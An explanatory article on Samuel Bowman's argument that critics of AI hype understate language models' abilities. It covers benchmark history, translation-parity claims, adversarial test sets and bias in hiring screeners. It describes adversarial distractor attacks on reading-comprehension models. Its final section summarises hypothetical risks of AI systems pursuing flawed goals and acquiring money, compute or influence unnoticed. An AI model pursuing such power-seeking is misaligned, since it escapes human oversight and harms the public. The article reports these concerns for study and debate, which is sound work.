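# The objection that critics of AI hype understate what language models can do

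## Background: language models, hype and the critics who answered it

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to predict words, and they are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies have often promoted them with inflated claims, and some researchers and writers have responded by stressing what the models cannot do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, objected that this response often goes too far. His complaint was mainly about his fellow researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

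Underclaiming is Bowman's word for claims implying that the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. Overclaiming is the opposite fault, and "hype" is overclaiming that has become widespread and promotional. People who overclaim generally exaggerate the merits of their own methods. Underclaiming, as Bowman notes, often means playing down existing methods, which are usually somebody else's, so it can pass for modesty.

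The dispute is about capability, meaning what a system can do on a specified kind of task under specified conditions, regardless of how it works inside. Many of the disputed claims belong to what can be called the deflationary critique, the argument that language models are much less than they seem, for example because they only imitate text without understanding it.

### How language models work

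A language model estimates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to appear at a given place in a text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. The model writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Early versions usually looked back over five words or fewer. Engineers used them as parts of larger systems, for instance to choose among the sentences that a speech recogniser had proposed.

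Before 2018, a team that wanted a program to answer questions or label the parts of a sentence needed many examples labelled by hand. Pretraining then reduced that need. Developers first train a network on a large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text, then adjust it to a particular job with a much smaller set of labelled examples. On the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, a system that used ELMo, an early pretrained model, needed 1% of the training data to match what the older system achieved with 10%.

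Google's BERT, released in autumn 2018, combined pretraining with the Transformer, a network design whose performance kept improving as developers enlarged it and gave it more text. BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. It could attempt a new task, such as summarising an article, when given a few examples or none.

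After pretraining the models that people use in 2026, developers train them to follow instructions and to favour the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic checkers prefer. Reasoning modes let the models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and tools let them search the web or run code. These later additions account for a growing share of the improvement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*).

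Researchers measure and compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer separate them. A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and surrounding software that testers use to draw out what a model can do. A model may get a long multiplication wrong when it has to answer at once but right when it can run code, so failure under one set-up is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task at all.

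### Success stories and negative results, 2017 to 2021

Benchmark scores in NLP rose very quickly in these years. BERT achieved the best results on several well-known tests of reading comprehension and common sense, and it attracted many researchers. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited the BERT paper.

Other researchers kept finding that systems got high scores by using shortcuts. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added text to test passages and fooled many of the best reading-comprehension systems, but not people. Two years later Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao traced BERT's near-human score on a test of argument comprehension to giveaway words such as "not". When they rebalanced the test so that these words no longer pointed to the right answer, BERT did no better than guessing.

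Bowman welcomes this work, which prompted more careful ways of testing. He also grants that it is rational to be very sceptical of an impressive score when earlier ones have usually led to disappointment. He objects to pessimism that went further than the evidence supported and could lead the field to underestimate its own systems.

### The claim of human parity in translation

The clearest case of hype in this period was in machine translation. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did. They defined parity as having no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine translations and to human ones. Bilingual crowd workers read one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, and rated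 from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0, the professional translation 68.5 and Google Translate 54.1.

Hassan and colleagues did not claim in their paper that the result would hold for other languages or subjects, and they pointed out that parity did not mean freedom from error. Microsoft's main announcement kept some of this caution. It referred to sentences from news articles and included a warning from Ming Zhou, one of the researchers, that many challenges remained. A shorter post on the company's translation blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), opened with the plain statement that the system could translate "with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English".

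Microsoft had released its data, and by August two groups had used it to test the claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators and showed them the human and machine versions together. The translators first judged which version of a single sentence better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. They chose the machine's 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a statistical tie. When they compared whole articles, the machine's share fell to 37% and the human's rose to 52%. Some mistakes are noticeable only across several sentences. In one six-sentence article about a new app, for example, the machine gave the app three different names.

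Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the test's 2,001 Chinese sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for an earlier competition. Microsoft's system was in effect translating them back, which is easier for a machine because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was rated significantly better, both in a new experiment and in a reanalysis of Microsoft's own ratings. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than bilingual researchers without translation training did. The new experiment had only five evaluators and covered one language direction, as Toral and colleagues acknowledge.

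Members of both groups later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), for which they counted errors in translations of 150 sentences. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 sentences and the professional translation in 81. A second professional translation, which its vendor had edited heavily to make it read well, had errors in 103, and raters did not significantly prefer it to the machine translation for accuracy. The size of the gap therefore depended partly on which professional translation was used for comparison. By then WMT, the annual translation conference whose test Microsoft had used, had adopted two of the critics' proposals by using only original source texts and showing raters the surrounding document. Under the new rules, human translators clearly beat an English-to-Czech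 system that had outscored a human translation the year before.

Bowman cites the parity claim as an especially clear example of hype, because it promised far more than most people would take "human-level translation" to mean. The rebuttals did not underclaim. They named the system, worked from its actual output and specified the conditions under which the claim failed. Toral and colleagues added that translation quality seemed to be improving quite dramatically.

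Machine translation kept improving. By September 2026 leading models were close to the ceiling on standard translation tests, and for *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) recruited 260 contributors to find sentences that the models still mistranslated. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated one of these, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record," into Czech with the feminine word for nurse. The collection accepts an example only if at least eight of ten automatic translations fail on it, so failures there do not indicate how well the models handle ordinary text, as its makers acknowledge.

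### The critics and the "stochastic parrot"

Four people come up repeatedly below. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both computer scientists, led Google's AI ethics team together. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also worked on that team and later joined the research institute that Gebru founded. Hanna and Bender wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype.

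Bender, Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Angelina McMillan-Major, and Mitchell signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper was well known before it was published. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru refused to do either without further discussion, and wrote that she would plan a date to leave if the company would not explain its request. Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her, and many of its employees protested.

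Most of the paper is about the resources large models use and the people they may harm. Bender and colleagues begin with energy. They cite an estimate that training one Transformer, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the effects of a warming climate when nobody builds comparable models for their languages.

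They also argue that text from the internet over-represents some groups of people, and that developers' filters can make this worse. GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 2016 two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. A common filter discards every page that contains any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which also removes pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another. They recommend collecting no more text than a project can afford to document.

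The title phrase "stochastic parrots" refers to a third concern, misplaced trust. People read intention into fluent language because they are used to hearing it from humans, who mean something by it. The authors argue that nobody means anything by a language model's output. The program is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities (stochastic means randomly determined), and no person is accountable for the result. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

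The paper does state flatly that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in tasks that researchers approach with language models, and it concludes that high benchmark scores may be leading research astray. This claim rests partly on an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. Yet many of the dangers the paper describes require models that work rather well. For example, a model is useful to an extremist recruiter only if it can write convincingly.

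When the paper came out, UW News, the University of Washington's news service, presented it as a review of risks and put racism and environmental damage first. The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon spread beyond the paper. Shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", and the American Dialect Society nominated the term as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. By then sceptics were using it as shorthand for the view that language models understand nothing of what they produce, and some people heard it as an insult to the technology. This shorthand left out the paper's points about energy use and its statistics on Reddit. The description had been written with BERT and GPT-3 in view, but people now applied it to language models in general, including ones that developers had since trained in quite different ways.

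### What models can do in December 2026

In a February 2026 passage quoted in the law-blog post *AI Safety* (2026), Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They also reported that AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. Heise online noted that the same systems still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting objects. As of December 2026, newer models have gone well past the February results in mathematics and programming.

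## How research papers come to understate what models can do

Bowman took his examples from published NLP papers, nearly all from 2020 and 2021, and sorted them into four case studies. In most of these, he accepts the original research and objects to how later papers interpreted it. The models came out between 2017 and 2020 and are long obsolete, but researchers could make the same mistakes with any model.

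### Old failures cited as current

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, was a standard reading test of the late 2010s. It has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. Researchers score it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in a system's answer overlap with those in the correct one. By mid-2017 the best system scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people.

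In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that systems got their scores by looking for a sentence that shared words with the question. To test this, they added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that looked like the question but did not answer it. For example, one paragraph mentions that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. One system answered correctly with the original paragraph, but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" when they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

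A program drafted the extra sentences. It first changed key words in the question, turning "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into a question about NBC and foreign distribution. Next it chose a false answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, "Central Park". It then used about 50 hand-written rules to combine the two into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers corrected the English and threw out any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

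Jia and Liang ran the attack in two main versions. AddSent tries up to five approved sentences on a system and keeps the one that lowers its score most, while AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random. AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. AddOneSent lowered human readers' score only slightly, from 92.6 to 89.2.

All sixteen systems predated pretrained models such as BERT. To show what had changed since, Bowman compared ReasoNet, which had the best ordinary SQuAD score of the sixteen, with two later models that Zhou, Nie and colleagues tested in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020).

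| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD (F1) | AddSent (F1) | AddOneSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Bowman concludes that progress through 2019 had already cut error rates in half, but this figure is rough. Mnemonic Reader, another 2017 system, was harder to fool than ReasoNet. It scored 46.6 on AddSent and 56.0 on AddOneSent, and XLNet made 42% and 48% fewer errors than it did. The two groups may also have scored AddSent differently. Jia and Liang took the worst result for each of 1,000 questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues list 3,560 items, so they may have averaged over all the candidate sentences, which would make their scores look better. On the other hand, they used the "base" versions of BERT and XLNet, although larger versions existed.

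The attack still worked on XLNet, which lost 20 points on AddSent. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, still had a measurable weakness of a related kind. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested models by adding whole fake paragraphs that led plausibly to a wrong answer. GPT-4 resisted better than the other models tested, but its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. The researchers could afford to test it on only 250 questions. Distracting text therefore kept causing errors for years, though scores fell much less than they had in 2017.

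Many later papers cited the 2017 result without mentioning which systems had failed. Bowman's main example is Linzen's award-winning 2020 paper, *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* Linzen cited Jia and Liang for the claim that when "current deep learning systems" meet unfamiliar kinds of data, "their behavior is unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman objects that readers will take the failure for a basic feature of neural language models.

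Linzen had more evidence than this suggests. The same sentence cites a 2019 study in which BERT tended to infer from "the detective followed the suspect" that the suspect had followed the detective. BERT was a pretrained model and only a year and a half old when Linzen wrote. By then, though, T5, a much larger pretrained model, had scored more than 20 points higher on a leading benchmark. The claim about current systems therefore had some support, but little of it came from Jia and Liang.

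Bowman's other two examples are plainer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review article, calls the sixteen systems of 2017 simply "state-of-art". *Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites the attack as evidence that "deep learning models" are vulnerable, then introduces an improved version of BERT, a model that Jia and Liang could not have tested. Bowman found these examples among highly cited papers from the previous two years. He says there are others but does not estimate what share of the papers citing Jia and Liang make the mistake.

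### Analyses of superseded models

A paper can understate what current models can do even when it names the model it tested, because studies of a model's weaknesses usually come out well after the paper that announced its successes. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a leading NLP conference. None examined a model released since summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which dated from autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. He later repeated this for another conference, EMNLP, held in late 2021, and found a median of two years. These samples are too small to establish the exact lag, which researchers were still auditing in 2026.

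Bowman considers the analysts only partly to blame. Careful work takes time, and researchers who want to build on an earlier finding have a reason to keep using the model that produced it. But anyone reading the recent literature on a problem will find the newest systems' successes alongside older systems' failures, and if the failures are bad enough, the successes start to look doubtful. Bowman also points out that developers try to reproduce a model's successes in the next generation and eliminate its failures, so an old failure is a less reliable guide to a new model than an old success.

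Bowman considers the papers that tested only BERT a missed opportunity, because newer models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa ran on nearly identical software and researchers could generally have swapped them in. He illustrates this with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which the reader works out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" means the trophy. The version he cites is one of the eight language tasks in *SuperGLUE* (2019). The model sees a sentence with one pronoun and one noun marked, and decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun. Bowman calls the task "few-shot", meaning that it supplies few examples to learn from.

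BERT scored 64.3% on this task. Giving the most common answer every time would have scored 65.1%, and people scored 100%. DeBERTa, a later model introduced in *DeBERTa* (2020), scored 95.9%. A reader who knew only BERT's result would have concluded that pretrained models had no grasp of such sentences, when a newer model was getting nearly all of them right.

The gap reflects more than the difference between the two models. The SuperGLUE paper attributes BERT's poor score to a small training set that had not been enlarged with automatically generated examples. Other researchers had already used that technique to reach 90.4% on an earlier version of the task. DeBERTa's score came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as BERT, and its developers had added a special step to its training. RoBERTa, which had the same structure as BERT but about ten times as much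 pretraining data, came out only nine months after BERT and scored 89.0%.

BERT's failure thus depended partly on how researchers had prepared it for the test. This makes it even weaker evidence about what language models in general could do in 2019. It also means that an analyst who only replaced BERT with DeBERTa might not have seen the full jump to 96%.

### A claim about meaning cited as a test result

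The third case study concerns Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, made without test scores, that form alone gives no access to meaning. Bowman finds the argument convincing under some common definitions of "meaning", but he complains that other researchers cite it as though Bender and Koller had tested particular models and found that they failed.

In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), for instance, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych cited Bender and Koller for the claim that closer study of large language models' success had found them "simply better in leveraging biased patterns" rather than better at understanding language. Experiments can check whether models exploit biased patterns, and some experiments at the time supported the claim for particular models and tests. But Bender and Koller's argument is about what any system could learn from text alone. Bowman points out that it doesn't predict how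 well a model will perform on a task that takes place entirely in text.

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) accurately summarised Bender and Koller's argument that meaning cannot be learned from form. Oddly, they then cited it as a reason to adopt their new regularisation technique, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A model trained with the technique still learns from form alone, so if Bender and Koller are right, the technique cannot solve the problem they describe, and any improvement it brings must come from solving a different one. Bowman worries that readers will infer that Bender and Koller had found a specific, repairable defect in recent models.

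He lists several more papers with similar claims, including a forecast of future language technologies and an article introducing a database of Croatian words. The argument had therefore spread well beyond the debate in which it began.

### Adversarial test sets read as absolute scores

An adversarial test set consists of examples that a chosen model, called the adversary, gets wrong. Researchers began building such sets as ordinary benchmarks became saturated. The method guarantees a hard test, at least for a while, but makes the scores easy to misread.

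Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 test items correctly, a score of 95%. If someone makes a new test from the 500 items it missed, the same model scores 0%. Now suppose a second model also scored 95% on the original test, and its errors included 400 of the 500 items the first model missed. It scores 20% on the new test. Its other 100 errors were on items the first model answered correctly, so the new test doesn't include them.

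The calculation for any other model is:

score = 1 − (errors it shares with the adversary ÷ all the adversary's errors)

This formula leaves out accuracy on the original 10,000 items. A third model could make 1,000 errors on those items, twice as many as the others, and still score 50% on the new test if it repeated only 250 of the first model's mistakes. It would rank above two models that are clearly better. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that such tests encourage developers to build models that are different without being better. They suggested that a team could gain an advantage by avoiding any text the adversary was trained on, which would make the two models less likely to make the same mistakes.

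Something close to the invented example happened with a real test. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a short passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. Crowd workers received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement to match. They saw the model's guess at once and could keep trying until it got one wrong, with up to five tries in the first round of the project and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked that the intended label was correct, and only confirmed errors went into the test sets.

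In the first round, people wrote statements to try to fool BERT, and 18% of the statements led to confirmed errors. BERT scored 0.0% on the resulting test "by design", as Nie and colleagues note, but 91.3% on SNLI, an ordinary test of the same task. In the next two rounds, people tried to fool RoBERTa models instead, and the share of statements that led to confirmed errors fell to between 8% and 9%.

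Those error rates are much more informative about the models than the zero is. Nie and colleagues concluded from them that the progress over three rounds was impressive, and that the field still had a long way to go if untrained people could fool the best models fairly easily. Both conclusions are reasonable, and neither depends on the score on the final test.

The results also show how much a model's rank can depend on which model the test targeted. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary data, RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI and BERT scored 91.3%. On the first-round test, which targeted BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored zero. On the third-round test, which targeted RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 22.1% and BERT scored 28.8%, both below the 33% that a model would get by guessing. Nie and colleagues took the low scores in the later rounds as a sign that workers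 had found weaknesses common to this class of model. They had some grounds for this, since they had rotated several versions of RoBERTa to keep workers from exploiting the quirks of a single one.

#### Why a careful person could score zero

Bowman goes further and argues that one could build an adversarial test on which a careful, well-qualified person would get nothing right, because many language questions have no single correct answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say it doesn't, but pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl also cite a study that found significant ambiguity in about 20% of the examples across several inference datasets.

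Benchmarks usually treat the majority judgement as the right answer. A careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority for good reasons, and the scoring will count each disagreement as an error. That reader would score 0% on a test made up entirely of those disagreements. Nie and colleagues reduced this danger by requiring other people to agree with each label, but a question can still be ambiguous when two or three checkers agree on the answer.

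Jia and Liang had already seen a mild form of this effect in their human readers. On AddSent, which keeps the worst result of up to five attempts, human F1 dropped to 79.5, about ten points below the score on AddOneSent. They attributed most of the drop to ordinary mistakes. If five groups of people answer the same question, there is a good chance that one will get it wrong, and AddSent counts only that group's answer.

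Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, measured how much this kind of selection matters in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used AFLite, a program that trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations that a chosen model, the adversary, forms of the test items. It then removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They ran it with 18 adversaries on four existing tests. On one inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, and scores fell most for models built on the same base as the adversary. AFLite kept a disproportionate number of the items on which human annotators had disagreed, as one would expect if disputed labels account for many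 of a good model's "errors".

#### How later papers used the scores

Bowman found several papers citing Adversarial NLI that never mention how its creators chose the examples. Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited it for the claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Hidey and colleagues (2020) cited it as evidence that models have difficulty with numerical reasoning and word meaning. But the dataset is a set of confirmed failures, which leaves out the examples with negation that the model handled correctly. Results on it can therefore show that a model sometimes gets negation wrong, but not that it ignores negation.

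Bowman makes a similar complaint about the "stochastic parrots" paper, which flatly denies that language models understand language, partly on the basis of results of this kind. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors described the filtering as a careful way to remove the misleading cues that models had been exploiting. Bowman replies that AFLite, which relies on weak classifiers, avoids an automatic score of zero but can still distort absolute scores by any amount. Liu and colleagues (2020) wrote that models like BERT "may still suffer catastrophic failures in adversarial scenarios", which Bowman calls true but trivial, and easy to misread.

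In the paper, Bowman criticised only the absolute scores and treated the ranking of models as a separate matter. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he called the method "unfixably broken" for making benchmarks, for rankings as well as absolute scores. He still thought it promising for collecting training data and studying how models behave. Phang and colleagues had been more cautious. They asked researchers to keep the problems in mind and did not rule out adversarial tests for evaluation.

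### The dispute over causes

Bowman presents underclaiming as largely a reaction to hype. Before his paper was published at the ACL conference in 2022, he posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. One commenter accepted his criticisms of particular papers but doubted his account of the authors' motives. The commenter argued that academics understate earlier work in many fields, including those with little or no hype to resist.

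The commenter suggested more ordinary reasons. Researchers who propose a new method benefit when existing methods look bad, and they need to show that the problem they are solving is still unsolved. Many are also careless about citations. Once a paper becomes the standard citation on a subject, others repeat the reference without checking it, and some keep citing papers that their authors have retracted.

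These reasons fit several of Bowman's examples better than the reason he gives. Zhang and colleagues, who cited the 2017 attack, were introducing an improved BERT. As the commenter remarked, it would be strange to fight hype by saying that language systems cannot do something and then presenting a new system that can. Jang and Lukasiewicz also had a technique to promote. The review article that called the 2017 systems "state-of-art" covered attacks on images and graphs as well as text, and may simply repeat an old description.

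Another reader added a recent example, Delphi, a system trained to make ethical judgements. Its developers reported 91% accuracy on their own test, compared with 52%, about the level of chance, for GPT-3. According to this reader, GPT-3 scored low because it was given no examples and an unfamiliar format. With better prompts and a few examples it reached about 84%, which the developers left out of their abstract. A comparison like this understates what the older model can do and so exaggerates the new one's advantage.

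Bowman largely agreed. He replied that an earlier draft had contained a section on some of these motives, and he gave three reasons for dropping it. First, he was about to criticise many colleagues by name and expected them to be more receptive if he assumed the best about them. Second, a large and growing part of NLP research, perhaps the majority, analyses models or builds datasets, and people doing that work have less to gain from making older methods look bad. Third, the fuller explanation would have taken a lot of space in an already long paper. He conceded that his framing was a little too charitable and implied implausible motives for some authors.

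The published version keeps the emphasis on hype, but in its section on remedies Bowman describes the core issue as "sloppy communication about results". He proposes a reporting rule that authors should specify what kind of model failed, which would apply whatever their motives. Resistance to hype remains a good explanation for the "stochastic parrots" paper, whose authors had no rival model to promote and were openly worried about exaggerated claims. Linzen's motive is harder to classify, since he was criticising the field's benchmarks to propose better ones. Neither Bowman nor the commenter had evidence about motives beyond the papers themselves.

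## Why understating abilities is said to do harm

Bowman argues that any scientific field that lets misleading claims stand wastes time on problems it does not have and loses the trust of funders, reporters and companies. He calls underclaiming dangerous for three further reasons, which concern harmful systems already in use, preparation for more capable ones, and the possibility of a catastrophe.

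### Warnings that operators ignore

In 2021 companies were already using language systems in sensitive settings, and typical systems showed serious biases of race and gender. Bowman saw no reliable way to remove these biases and no reason to expect larger models to solve the problem. Researchers who worry about such systems may want to stress how little the models can do, in the hope that companies will hold back. He thinks this can easily backfire, for the following reasons:

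1. A system can be useful to the company that operates it and harmful to other people.
2. The operator sees first-hand that the system is useful.
3. Researchers tell the operator that the system does not understand language, or make some similarly broad negative claim.
4. The operator decides that these researchers are unreliable.
5. The operator then ignores their other warnings, including accurate ones about bias.

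The operator is wrong to think the system's usefulness refutes the researchers, since a system can be useful without understanding anything. But the argument only requires that operators react this way, and many probably would, because "it does not understand language" sounds like a prediction that the system will handle language badly. If researchers say outright that the system does not work, the operator's experience does contradict them.

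This is a claim about how people behave, and Bowman offers no study of operators to support it. A reader of his draft asked whether there was any empirical basis for judging which approach reduces harm. He replied that this was a missed opportunity, and that he knew of no good parallel in the history of any other applied field.

Operators may also ignore a warning because the harm falls on someone else and fixing it costs money. Even a researcher with a perfect record might not persuade them, in which case courts and regulators have to apply the pressure. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face a class action alleging discrimination. But judges and regulators also need expert evidence, so researchers' credibility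 still matters.

### The case of a résumé screener

Hiring is one of Bowman's own examples, and it came up again when a former supervisor, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2023), challenged him about the paper in *Podcast episode*. Potts described the kind of email he gets from strangers who are using a Stanford model to make predictions about job applications and want help with the software. The model was trained on movie reviews and has no information about professional life. Potts is tempted to answer "No way", even though this might be a slight understatement, since some version of the project would probably work.

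Bowman agreed that hasty résumé screening was a dumb idea. He thought researchers could show with rigorous evidence that such a tool would go wrong, so they had no need to exaggerate. His paper is mainly about how researchers talk to one another, but its credibility argument is about people outside research, and it applies to them only if researchers' habits of speech spread, as the phrase "stochastic parrot" did.

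Suppose an employer uses a recent language model to decide which applicants get a phone interview. The model gets through thousands of applications in an afternoon, and the people it picks seem fine. If a researcher says the model cannot understand a résumé, the employer will point to the shortlist as evidence that it can.

Bias is much harder for the employer to see. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, treated both applicants alike in 94% of the pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times.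 That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American companies.

Nobody would notice a gap of that size by reading applications one at a time. The employer sees the benefits every day but can learn about the bias only from an audit, so they have to trust whoever carries it out. This makes Bowman's argument stronger than his own version of it, because a researcher who has lost the employer's trust has no other way to convince them that the bias exists.

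The employer's view of the benefits is also incomplete. Employers see how the people they hire turn out, but not how good the rejected applicants would have been, so a researcher who says that a screener chooses badly may be right even when the employer is satisfied. A researcher can establish this by measuring the screener's performance. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, compares language models with a commercial hiring model on real résumés, using separate measures for accuracy and bias. Both measures are necessary because improving one can worsen the other. Gao and colleagues cite research on lending in which machine learning predicted more accurately but also widened disparities between racial groups.

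Warnings about bias can go out of date too. Of the thirteen later models that Gao and colleagues tested for racial bias, nine favoured the Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men. The tests used a single prompt, with reasoning switched off in OpenAI's newer models, and other set-ups may give different results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of the field, cites two 2024 audits that found race and gender affected language models' hiring decisions. One of them found many of the same disparities as in older hiring software.

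A researcher who uses results from GPT-3.5-turbo to tell an employer in 2026 that language models favour white men therefore runs the same risk as one who says the models cannot read a résumé. It would be safer to name the model, the test and the size of the gap, and to offer to repeat the test on the employer's own system.

### Preparing for systems that work

Bowman's second argument is that understating abilities makes it harder to prepare for AI's future effects. He expected progress over the following years or decades to cause upheavals in education, medicine, law and services, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation campaigns far more effective. These effects depend on the technology working well. Preparing for them takes technical, social and political work, and the people doing that work need to know what current systems can do. Governments and companies are also unlikely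 to act if researchers will not admit that the field is making progress.

Planners decide how much to spend on preparing for an event according to how likely they think it is, and understated claims about AI lower that estimate. They may still prepare for what experts call impossible, since cities build defences against floods that they consider very unlikely. The harm also depends on the kind of claim. A paper that presents a model's failure as a limit of neural networks in general, as Bowman thought Linzen's did, sounds like a forecast, whereas a statement that a particular model fails at a task leaves open what next year's model will do.

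A reader of the draft questioned the assumption that the effects of AI systems grow as the systems get better. The reader suggested that the effects might grow simply because more people use the systems, even where using them is a bad idea. Bowman answered that researchers in NLP and related fields were already discussing this, and that he had little to add. The reader's point is still a serious qualification. Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated "good morning" because people trusted a system that worked badly.

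Underclaiming hides the harm that effective systems can do, such as cheap surveillance, and overclaiming hides the harm done by systems that fail, so planners need to prepare for both. Bowman reasonably expects harm from effective systems to grow as the technology improves, but that would not end the harm from failing ones. In 2021 he presented no evidence that governments had been misled about what language models could do.

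### The argument from catastrophic risk

Bowman wrote the paper partly to introduce NLP researchers to the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. When he posted the draft, he said that, judging from a few conversations at conferences, most active researchers did not know the arguments for this or did not see how they related to language models.

Bowman summarised four concerns in the published paper. The organisations that first build highly capable AI could become too powerful for anyone to hold to account. Developers might give a system the wrong objective, or the system might learn a flawed version of the right one. A system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire money, computing power or influence. People may fail to spot these dangers, because nobody can directly read the workings of a neural network, and they may deploy a dangerous system anyway because it is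 useful. Bowman considered none of these arguments conclusive, but he knew of no straightforward way to refute any of them.

He then argues that NLP researchers need an accurate account of what language models can do, whether or not the concerns are sound. If the concerns are sound, researchers should put less effort into building larger models and more into understanding, controlling and evaluating them, and should press for better oversight. If the concerns are unsound, researchers should correct them, because one foundation alone had already spent more than $200 million on such risks and public alarm could lead to rules that block useful technology.

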